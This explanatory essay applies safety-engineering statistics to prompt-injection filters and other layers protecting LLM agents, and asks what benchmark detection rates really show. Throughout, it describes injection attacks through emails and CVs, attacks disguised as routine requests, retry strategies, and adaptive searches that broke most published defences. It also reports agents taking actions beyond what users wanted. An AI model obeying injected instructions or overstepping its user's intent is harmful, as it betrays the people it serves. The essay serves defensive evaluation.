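# Justifying reliability claims for one security layer in a defence-in-depth system

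## What is being claimed when one layer is called reliable?

A prompt-injection filter inspects text on its way into a language model and blocks whatever it classifies as an attack. Vendors and researchers usually describe such a filter by its detection rate, the share of attacks that it stops. Most operators combine a filter with other safeguards, so they need to know how often an attack gets past all of them. Engineers who design protection systems for reactors and chemical plants have long faced the same difficulty, because they have to support claims about a whole plant with tests of single components.

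### Prompt injection and the filter

A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it. An application built on one combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside material, such as a web page, CV or email, into one input. Prompt injection is text placed in that input, often within the outside material, that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV that tells a recruiter's screening tool to approve the candidate.

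That example comes from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by separating the data from the command so that the database never executes the data. This fix can't be applied to a language model, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

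Email is an obvious route of attack, since anyone can send one. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human users and AI assistants. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an earlier example that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. The email looked like routine office correspondence, and in testing it worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

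A filter is meant to catch such an email before the model reads it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) treats the detector as a classifier that gives each input a risk score and flags inputs above a chosen threshold as attacks. Products handle flagged inputs differently. Gemini, Google's assistant, leaves out suspicious messages and shows the user a notice, according to a Google help page. Other products only attach a warning to the suspicious text and pass it on, so they can detect an attack without stopping it.

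The miss rate is the share of attacks that a layer lets through, or one minus the detection rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces misses but raises false alarms, and a filter that blocked every email would have a detection rate of 100%. So a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Most real traffic is harmless, as Akinrele and Gowda point out, so even a modest false-alarm rate can make a filter unusable. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, an office that receives 10,000 harmless emails a day would lose 100 of them.

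### The layers around the filter

In OpenAI's experience, filters do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because detecting a well-made injection is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to recognise it. Changing the filter's threshold does not remove this weakness, so developers add protection at later steps between the email and the harmful act.

Some of that protection comes from the model itself, which developers train to ignore instructions contained in outside material. OpenAI credits training with defeating most of the attacks on ChatGPT that it knows of. Resistance varies greatly between models. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) tested two small, publicly downloadable models in 156 attack episodes each, with a strict check on the actions the models proposed. The models proposed the attacker's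 intended action in 64% and 84% of the episodes.

A proposed action still has to run. Many assistants are agents, meaning that the model can use tools to do things like send a message, change a file or query a database. The most direct safeguard is to withhold the tool. An assistant that cannot send email cannot leak a document by email, whatever its model has read. David C wants designers to concentrate on limits of this kind, which follow fixed rules and do not depend on a language model's judgement. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also favours fixed rules wherever a rule can express the security property, with detectors to reduce the remaining risk.

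An action gate is a finer limit that checks each action just before it runs. The gate in *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for injection attacks on agents, uses fixed rules to allow the action, block it or refer it to a person. *LivePI* pairs the gate with a filter because the gate acts only after the model has read and reasoned over the hostile text. In the experiment by Aljumaily and colleagues, the strictest gate, which ties permissions to the current task, let the attacker's action through in 1.3% of episodes with one model and 7.7% with the other.

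When a gate refers an action to a person, that person is also a layer, and a weaker one than one might expect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked through a session of permission requests in which the experimenters had replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated gate blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work.

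Defence in depth means protecting a system with several layers, so that harm occurs only if all the relevant ones fail. The layers deployed together form a stack. Companies divide the stack in different ways. Red Hat, a software company, sorts its safeguards by where they act (on the input, on the output, or while the model uses tools), whereas Microsoft (2025) sorts mainly by purpose, into prevention, detection and limiting the impact. Which layers are relevant depends on the harm. For example, a gate on outgoing mail does not count as a layer against an injection that only falsifies a summary, because the injection never triggers the gate.

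### Demands and probabilities

In safety engineering, a demand is an occasion on which a protective layer has to act. For a filter, each arriving attack is a demand. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the layer fails on a demand chosen at random from the attack profile, which is the mix of attacks that the system meets in use. If that mix changes, the pfd can change even if the filter stays the same.

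A gate's miss rate can depend heavily on the mix of dangerous actions it is tested on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the automated gate missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent, with no attacker involved, had gone beyond what the user wanted. (Its false-alarm rate was 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees.) Both miss rates are correct, so a claim about the gate's miss rate needs to specify which kind of action it covers.

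Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability is the proper way to handle a system owner's uncertainty about when the next successful attack will come and what form it will take. Some security specialists object that attackers act deliberately, so chance does not come into it. Littlewood and Strigini reply that deliberateness describes how a failure happens and does not remove the owner's uncertainty. They concede that the probabilities are hard to estimate and will rest heavily on expert judgement.

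### An invented email assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads and summarises incoming mail, searches shared files and sends replies. Every figure for this assistant is made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

A filter screens each email before the model sees it. On a benchmark of 1,000 attacks, the filter missed 50, or 5%. The model follows 10% of the injections it reads. An action gate then checks each action the model attempts and misses 5% of the harmful ones. No person approves anything, and an attack succeeds when a harmful action runs.

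Now send 40,000 attacks. The filter lets 2,000 of them through, the model obeys 200 of those, and the gate allows 10 of the resulting actions. As a product of miss rates:

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000.

Without the filter, all 40,000 attacks reach the model. The model obeys 4,000, and the gate allows 200 of those, so 1 attack in 200 succeeds. Adding the filter cuts the number of successes from 200 to 10, a factor of twenty.

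Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities assumes that the failures are independent, meaning that one layer missing an attack does not change the chance that another misses it. Littlewood and Strigini give the textbook example of two pieces of software that each fail on one demand in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail together on one demand in a million.

### Three claims behind one percentage

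The company's supplier can now state the filter's result in at least three ways. They sound alike, and a sales document can switch from one to another within a paragraph.

"The filter scored 95% on this test" describes a past result for one version of the filter, at one threshold, against one set of 1,000 attacks. Anyone with the same materials can check it by counting.

"The filter will stop 95% of attacks in use" is a forecast. The test score supports it only if the benchmark represents the attack profile and the deployed filter is the tested one, with the same threshold and form of input. For the benchmark to represent the attack profile, future attacks must resemble the 1,000 test attacks in kind and proportion, and must continue to do so after attackers have encountered the filter. Anthropic explicitly declines to make this inference for its gate. After the safety organisation Apollo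 Research attacked the gate and Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks was 7%, and Anthropic warns readers not to take that as the miss rate on real traffic.

"The filter makes the whole system twenty times safer" concerns the stack. The factor of twenty is just one divided by the filter's miss rate, 1/0.05. The figures for the model and the gate appear in the calculation both with and without the filter, and they cancel. A supplier can therefore advertise the factor while knowing nothing about the customer's other layers, which is convenient, because the inference behind it is entirely about those layers. It requires that the model and the gate fail no more often on the attacks that slip past the filter than on attacks in general. It also requires that every harmful route passes through the filter, and that the other layers stay as they were once the filter is in place.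 (A company that trusts its new filter may give the assistant more permissions.)

"Safer" also needs a definition. In the invented example it means fewer successful attacks, and a forwarded lunch menu counts as much as a forwarded payroll file. Aljumaily and colleagues also score the severity of harm from 0 to 10, which can give a different picture. In one of their simulations, a model fully controlled by the attacker got at least one unauthorised action past the strictest gate in 23% of episodes, but average harm was only 0.69 because the actions that got through were minor.

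Claims about a stack often come without a number. For example, Claude Code screens both what the agent reads and what it does, and Anthropic argues that these two layers "compound", since getting past both is significantly harder than getting past either. Even with a number for the whole stack, we may not be able to tell what one layer added. Anthropic commissioned a test in which an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the automated safeguards on. But with the safeguards off, the average success rate for the company's latest models was only 0.09%, less than one success per 720 attempts, so there was almost nothing left for the extra layers to stop. The company adds that the results measure the underlying model and not every safeguard a deployment might have. In *Auto mode is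 now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, the independent developer Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic staff member as having said beforehand that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". He would like to believe it, but asks for more independent confirmation.

Safety engineers set out inferences like these in an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated context. In Littlewood and Strigini's view, much of the value of probabilities in an assurance case is that they let outsiders see an expert's reasoning and question each assumption. A layer's credit is the risk reduction that an assessor allows it to contribute to the claim about the whole system. Given the same test result, an assessor who accepted the other two layers' figures would sign off a figure of 1 in 4,000 if they gave the invented filter full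 credit and 1 in 200 if they gave it none.

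## What does a benchmark detection rate show about the filter alone?

The invented filter missed 50 of the 1,000 attacks in its benchmark, so its supplier reports a detection rate of 95%. How much a buyer can learn from that figure depends on how many attacks the test contained, how varied they were, and whether they resemble the attacks staff will receive. For now, we assume that attackers never adjust to the filter.

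### Sampling error

Even if the 1,000 attacks are independent random draws from the attack profile, the true miss rate may differ somewhat from 5%, because another 1,000 draws would probably not produce exactly 50 misses. A 95% confidence interval gives a plausible range for the true rate. Its lower end is the miss rate at which a test would produce 50 or more misses only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which a test would produce 50 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Here the interval runs from about 3.7% to 6.5%. The supplier's factor of twenty (1/0.05) could therefore be anything from about 15 to 27, even if the other assumptions behind it hold.

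A test with no misses also leaves some doubt about the true miss rate. If that rate is p, the chance that the filter stops n independent attacks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So 3,000 attacks without a miss support the claim that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. With one miss, the same claim requires about 4,700 attacks.

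According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, supporting the claim at 99% confidence takes 4,602 demands without a failure. This holds only if the testers select demands with the same probabilities as in real use and every result is judged correctly. Both conditions are hard to meet for a prompt-injection filter.

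### Variants of one template

Changing the names, the wording or the position of the hostile text can easily turn a small number of attacks into a large benchmark. Suppose the 1,000 attacks consist of 20 variants of each of 50 templates. A filter that recognises a template will tend to stop most of its variants, so the later variants add little information.

The within-template correlation measures this overlap. It is 0 if variants of the same template behave like unrelated attacks, and 1 if the filter always stops all of them or misses all of them. With m variants per template and a correlation of ρ, the test loses information by a factor called the design effect:

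1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5.

Here the correlation is 0.5, so the 1,000 attacks give about as much information as 95 independent ones (1,000/10.5). The interval around the 5% miss rate widens to roughly 2% to 11%. If the filter had missed nothing, the upper bound would be about 3% instead of 0.3%. Adding more variants of each template would hardly narrow the interval, because at this correlation 50 templates can't give more information than 100 independent attacks (50/0.5).

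The same caution applies to the 720 failed attempts in the test Anthropic commissioned. If the attempts were independent, they would support a success rate below about 1 in 240. If all ten runs of each scenario ended the same way, they would support only a rate below about 1 in 24. The supportable limit is probably between the two, and the results for each scenario would show where.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that there is often good reason to expect a program's successes and failures to be correlated. They cite earlier work by Salako and Zhao in which small departures from independence between tests significantly changed the result of an assessment.

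### Thresholds and rare attacks

The supplier measured the 95% detection rate at one threshold, which the customer may not be able to use. If ten attacks a day reach the office that loses 100 of its 10,000 harmless daily emails to false alarms, the filter flags 9.5 of the attacks on average, so about 1 alarm in 12 is real. If only one attack arrives each day, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real, even though the detection rate is still 95%. An office that finds this many false alarms intolerable will raise the threshold, and the filter will then miss more than 5% of attacks.

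Precision is the share of alarms that are real. A detector can do well on common summary scores and still have low precision. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that monitors an agent's behaviour and has an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case 87.9% of the time. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, and with attacks making up 2% of cases, its precision was only 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every real one.

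Precision in that study depended as much on the mix of harmless cases as on how rare attacks were, because several detectors flagged difficult harmless cases more often than ordinary ones. A report of a false-alarm rate should therefore describe the harmless traffic, just as a report of a miss rate should describe the attacks. An office that discusses computer security by email may see many more false alarms than a florist using the same filter.

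Adjusting the threshold can't always help. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 40,479 prompts, includes harmless prompts on security-related subjects. In its evaluation, no threshold kept false alarms on a difficult harmless set to 10% while holding F1, a score that combines detection rate and precision, at 0.95 or more. The wrongly blocked prompts had scores near the top of the scale, so a threshold high enough to let them through would also let through many attacks.

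### The same detectors on different benchmarks

Even with the false-alarm rate fixed, a detector's result can change completely from one benchmark to another. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen released detectors on the kind of text that an agent's filter screens, such as the records and confirmations that tools return. Without using a language model, Liu ran the tool calls that solve each task in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. The outputs were harmless by construction. Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean one. Liu also tested the detectors on a third benchmark, BIPIA, which hides attacks in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

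For each benchmark, Liu set the threshold so that a detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts. The detection rates for four of the detectors were:

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard's supplier could truthfully advertise a 95% detection rate, even though the filter would catch only 2% of attacks on an agent like AgentDojo's. At its default threshold, PIGuard catches more of these attacks, but it also flags 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, including a message confirming a changed password. A blocked output can stop the whole task, and Liu estimates that these false alarms would stop 59.8% of tasks.

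Detectors' rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 means the same order. The correlation between the two agent benchmarks was only 0.28. False-alarm rates carried over better, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks, so a buyer can learn more from someone else's test about a filter's false alarms than about its protection.

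Horizon-Labs' detector stopped all 584 injected outputs in τ-bench, so the zero-failure bound on its miss rate would be about 0.5% if those outputs were independent. They contain only 62 different attack instructions, so a more cautious bound is about 5%. On AgentDojo, with the threshold again set for 1% false alarms, the same detector missed 17.8%. This doesn't contradict either bound, because both apply only to attacks from the same source as those in τ-bench.

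Liu's results also have limits. The AgentDojo column is based on three attack templates, and PIGuard's detection rate was higher, at 7.9%, on five others. Liu also chose each threshold using the same harmless texts that were used to score the detector, an advantage no real operator has. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper limits on what a detector would achieve against an attacker who targets it.

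### Why detection rates fail to transfer

One explanation is contamination, the presence of test material in a detector's training data. Liu found that PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, so its 95.1% score on BIPIA looks more like a measure of memorization. Liu could audit only two of the detectors, because the others had too little public training data, and could find only exact copies, so the real overlap may be larger.

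Training on an attack does not always help a detector catch it, however. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as standalone short prompts. When the instructions appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Horizon-Labs's training data did not overlap with any of the benchmarks, but it included agent-style inputs, and the detector led on both agent benchmarks. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training data. The PIGuard comparison is weak evidence by itself, since only nine attacks were missing from the training data, but it fits the other results.

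Fomin (2026), who works for the security company Zenity, studied the same weakness in *When Benchmarks Lie* with a different kind of detector, one that reads a language model's internal activity. Fomin pooled 18 datasets containing 105,000 samples. When the training and test samples came from the same datasets, as is usual, the detector had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held back each dataset in turn and tested the detector on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. This means that in 1,000 pairs of one attack and one harmless text, the detector ranked the attack below the harmless text 88 times instead of 4.

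A detector can do well on the usual test by learning which dataset a sample came from. Six of Fomin's datasets contained only malicious samples and five contained only harmless ones, so recognising a dataset's style was often enough to classify a sample correctly. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. The gap remained even among datasets that mixed the two classes. Fomin tried several standard remedies, such as reweighting the samples, but none closed the gap.

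Akinrele and Gowda found a larger drop with a detector built on RoBERTa, a small language model. With false alarms fixed at 5%, it caught 95.7% of attacks from the same sources as its training data but only 58.3% of those in a new test set. The same-source test contained only 40 harmless prompts, so a 5% false-alarm rate means two prompts, and a 1% rate is impossible to measure.

### What the test counts as an attack

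Part of that drop may also come from the labels. The attacks in Akinrele and Gowda's new test set are harmful requests that a user might type directly, and they may contain no injection. A filter for incoming email need not block a text merely because its subject is unpleasant. A detector may therefore be better or worse at finding injections than its score on these requests suggests.

Labelling errors can move a miss rate in either direction. Suppose that ten of the invented benchmark's 1,000 attacks are really harmless, and the filter correctly lets all ten through. They count as misses, and removing them would lower the miss rate from 5% to 4% (40 out of 990). If the labeller had instead mistaken real attacks for harmless emails, any that the filter let through would count as correct decisions. Errors like these matter more as the claim gets stronger. Nobody can support a miss rate of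 1 in 1,000 with labels that are wrong 1 time in 100. (A correct label still does not show that the attack would have worked on the model behind the filter.)

Some attacks don't look like attacks, so a benchmark author may leave them out. *Nothing Breaks* (Han, 2026) tested a released detector on text that read like plausible engineering advice and led an agent to weaken a server's encryption. The detector scored the text close to zero and stopped none of 40 attempts. A threshold low enough to catch it would also block much honest advice. If such attacks made up 10% of those the invented company faced, the benchmark included none, and the filter missed them all, the real miss rate would be 14.5% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100%), even if the supplier's 5% miss rate were accurate for the other attacks.

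### The limit of testing without failures

Now suppose that the benchmark matches the attack profile, the labels are right and the filter misses nothing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how far such a record can support confidence in the future. They assumed that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate, and described an observer's initial beliefs about that rate with two numbers, a and b. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability that the program survives a further time t is

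((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

Setting a to 1 and b to 0 represents an observer with no prior belief, and the formula becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). This equals one half when t equals t₀, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000. By the same reasoning, a filter that has stopped 3,000 attacks has about even odds of stopping the next 3,000. Its chance of stopping all of the next 40,000, the number in the invented example, is about 7%.

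Littlewood and Strigini considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. An observer with no prior belief would need to see a billion hours of failure-free operation, which is more than 100,000 years, to have even odds that the next billion would also be failure-free. An observer who starts with strong beliefs still has to justify them. In one of their examples, someone who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must more or less believe the claim already.

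A supplier could also retrain the filter on the attacks it missed, but Littlewood and Strigini's data on debugging a military-style command and control system suggest diminishing returns from this. The total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures that the program had reached after 40 failures, and 70 times the average it had reached after 130. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so later fixes take longer to find and improve the program less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so success before the fix is weaker evidence about the program afterwards.

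In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the argument about twenty years later and thought its basic message still held. Cheap computing had made much longer tests possible, so more of the doubt now lay in the test equipment and the method for judging results. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as a pfd of 1 in 10,000, that other authors had attributed to them, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. For a filter, software can easily generate another million test attacks, but they will repeat any errors in the original templates and labels.

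### Turning confidence into one probability

A calculation for the whole stack needs a single failure probability for each layer, but a statement such as "95% confidence in a miss rate below 1%" gives both a bound and a confidence level. Engineers sometimes deal with this by establishing a stronger bound than the one they use. Someone who is 99% confident that a probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 100,000 might enter 1 in 1,000 in the calculation and treat it as certain. Bishop and colleagues worked out when this reasoning is safe.

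Let y be the claimed limit on the pfd and x the assessor's doubt about the claim. The assessor is 1 − x confident that the pfd is no higher than y, and will not say anything more specific. Many sets of beliefs fit that statement, so Bishop and colleagues take the most pessimistic one. If the claim is true, the pfd is exactly y. If the claim is false, the pfd is 1, meaning that the layer fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

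(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

With 95% confidence in a miss rate below 1%, x is 0.05 and y is 0.01, so the assessor would have to use 5.95% in the calculation, almost six times the claimed limit. The result can never be smaller than x, so an assessor with 5% doubt can't get below 5%, however strong the claim. The engineer with 99% confidence in 1 in 100,000 gets about 1 in 100, ten times worse than the supposedly cautious figure of 1 in 1,000. To justify 1 in 1,000 from belief alone, the engineer would need to be 99.91% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000.

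A short test can rule out the seemingly harsh assumption that a filter which falls short of its claim misses everything. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible values of the pfd, and updates it with test results. In conservative Bayesian inference, as Salako and Muhammad explain it, assessors specify only the parts of the prior for which they have strong evidence. They then calculate the least favourable conclusion that any prior consistent with those parts could give after the test.

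Even a few successful tests make a large difference. Bishop and colleagues give the example of an expert who is 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand is below 0.0005. The worst-case expected probability is 0.010495 before testing and 0.000573 after 50 demands without failure. For a filter, if the expert is 95% confident that the miss rate is no more than 1%, stopping 50 attacks in a row lowers the worst-case expected miss rate from 5.95% to about 1.04%. It falls because a filter that missed everything could not have stopped those attacks, and the most damaging possibility left is a miss rate of about 3%. The 50 attacks must be separate from the evidence behind the expert's initial confidence.

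A supplier that reports only a confidence level can make its product look worse than the test results would. Suppose a supplier reports 95% confidence that its filter misses at most 1% of attacks, based on a test in which the filter caught all 300 independent attacks. An assessor who knew the test result and initially treated every miss rate as equally likely would put the chance of missing the next attack at 1 in 302, or 0.33%. An assessor who knew only the reported confidence would have to allow for a chance as high as 5.95%.

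These worst cases apply to one randomly chosen demand. Bishop and colleagues warn that the chance of surviving many demands in a row needs a separate calculation, because the worst-case prior may be different. Salako and Muhammad solve that problem, including for tests that contain failures. The hypothetical filter would need their calculation because its test contained 50 misses, which would be strong evidence against any claim of a 1% miss rate.

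### What prior evidence can add

The worst case in Bishop and colleagues' basic calculation never falls below y, however long the filter goes without a miss, because the expert has stated no belief about values smaller than y. The expert could add a second belief, such as 20% confidence in a much lower pfd, but people are poor at estimating such small probabilities. The expert could also get past the limit by assigning some probability to the system having no faults at all. That may be reasonable for a very simple, formally verified program, but it is not an option for a filter already known to miss attacks.

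More ordinary evidence can support a lower y or a smaller x from the start. Salako and Muhammad mention successful operation in other environments, detailed analysis of parts of the code, and the quality of the development process. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) were cautious about how much a good process adds. If a developer's method met its target in all n previous projects, an observer who began with no opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes out of five give 6/7, or about 86%. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of similarity for software. Combining a good process with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect a dramatic improvement.

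For a prompt-injection filter, the most useful prior evidence would come from earlier use in a similar email system, if someone had checked the emails it let through for attacks. Without that check, a low number of reported misses may only mean that nobody noticed them. Results on several datasets that the developers kept out of training would also help, especially if each dataset had its own figure, because an average could hide that the filter catches 95% of attacks in one dataset and 2% in another.

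## Does the rate survive an attacker who adapts and retries?

A prompt-injection filter faces attackers who want it to fail, whereas a relief valve on a chemical tank only has to handle the pressure the process produces. Attackers choose which attacks to send, and they can change a blocked attack and try again. The invented filter's 5% miss rate does not account for any of this.

### The weakest class of attack

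Suppose 900 of the 1,000 attacks in the invented benchmark are plain commands and 100 are disguised as routine office requests. The filter missed 18 of the commands (2%) and 32 of the disguised requests (32%), or 5% of all attacks. An attacker who notices the difference will send only disguised requests, and the same filter will then miss about 32% of attacks.

In their 2004 paper on security, Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring intrusion detectors by category of attack, because attackers control the mix of attacks. Failure rates in real systems do differ by category. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for injections typed directly into the chat and higher rates for attacks that came through tools and outside content. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 worked in a restricted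 coding environment, but a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections against agents, a language-model judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful overall, with large differences between tasks.

If a supplier reports results by category, the buyer can plan for the worst figure. But that figure covers only the categories the supplier thought of, and any of them can contain a narrower category where the layer performs worse.

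### Retries

If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With a miss rate of 5%, ten attempts give an attacker a 40% chance of getting something past the filter, 14 give slightly better than even odds, and 100 give 99.4%. Lowering the miss rate to 1% still leaves a 63% chance over 100 attempts. (The model and the gate must also fail before any harm occurs.)

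The formula fails if the attacker resends the same text. Many filters are deterministic, so they always give the same text the same score, and ten copies of a blocked email amount to one attempt. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may follow an injection on the tenth reading after ignoring it nine times. An attacker who has found one email that passes a deterministic filter can therefore keep sending it, and each copy is a fresh attempt against the model alone.

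The formula also fails when some targets are harder than others. For the July 2026 system card of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which the model operates a computer. With the model's extended reasoning on and the extra safeguards off, 0.54% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, the formula predicts a 66% chance of breaking each scenario, so the attacker should have broken about nine of the 14, but it broke only one. All of the roughly 15 successes came from that scenario, where 7.5% of attempts succeeded.

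An older model shows a weaker version of the same effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. The formula, applied to the 4.7% rate, predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. Whenever scenarios differ in difficulty, using their average rate in the formula overstates how many will eventually be breached.

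An assessor therefore needs the number of scenarios broken as well as the share of attempts that succeeded. When Anthropic reran the computer-use test with its injection classifiers switched on, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.54% to 0.25%. A persistent attacker needed more attempts to succeed, but still broke one of the 14 scenarios.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The formula can also underestimate the attacker's chance of success, because it gives the hundredth attempt the same chance as the first. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against such attackers. Most had originally been published with attack success rates near zero. The researchers, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, used automated methods that learn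 from each failed attempt and also ran a competition for human attackers.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks outside material so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The third, RPO, is meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to obtain forbidden material. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it 98% of the time.

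Three more defences retrain the model. MetaSecAlign failed 96% of the time, up from a reported 2%. StruQ failed in every case tested, as did Circuit Breakers, another jailbreak defence. Two others, MELON and Data Sentinel, depend on keeping something secret from the attacker. MELON failed 76% of the time with one model even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked. Data Sentinel was reported to miss almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case.

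The remaining four defences are detectors like the invented filter. Nasr and colleagues tested them on tasks from AgentDojo, with an automated search that had up to 800 attempts at each scenario. The results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model behind the detector were:

| Detector | Scenarios broken by a fixed attack | Scenarios broken by adaptive search | Median attempts to first success |
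|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |

A successful attack had to pass the detector and also make Gemini act, so these rates measure the two together. The share of scenarios in which something got past the detector must have been at least as high as these rates. The medians leave out scenarios where the search never found a successful attack.

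On these figures, detectors mainly made the attacker work longer, raising the number of attempts from 13 to between 21 and 46. PIGuard did best, but with it in place the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a detector. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would remain as resistant at a threshold that users could tolerate.

A fixed test can miss a detector's benefit as well as its weakness. Against GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, with or without a detector, so the test could not have shown a benefit from any detector. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no detector and 49% with PIGuard.

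The search saw the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which could be considered an unfair advantage because somebody emailing a company would not see it. Nasr and colleagues follow the long-standing security principle that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows its design, and they deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. Their human attackers did better with much less information. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in each.

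The competition, which had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, also shows that an average success rate over attempts can be a poor measure of a defence. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a detector and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard added. A detector that only blocks text is very unlikely to have made the attacks easier. More likely, the two versions were attacked by different people or with different amounts of effort, and a per-attempt rate reflects those differences as well as the quality of the defence.

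### A defence that failed slowly

The automated search in that study usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer attack, in which one language model tried to extract three secrets from another model's instructions. The attacker sent ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds, revising them after seeing the replies. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

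Deep and colleagues tested nine configurations, one of which puts security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt. Over 25 rounds, it had a leak rate of 0.4%, and the worst leak scored 0.05 on a severity scale from 0 to 1. Over 277 rounds, the leak rate was 3.8% and the worst leak scored 0.95. They define the leak rate as a share of rounds, but one leak in 25 rounds would be 4%, so the 0.4% probably means one leak in 250 attacks.

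On that reading, a constant rate of 0.4% would have produced about 11 leaks in the 2,770 attacks of the longer run, whereas the reported 3.8% is about 105. One leak in 250 attacks is weak evidence for any rate, but the gap is too large for chance alone to explain. The severity scores stayed near zero for most of the run and then jumped in a single round, as they did for every defence in the study that eventually broke, so an operator watching for gradual decline would have had little warning.

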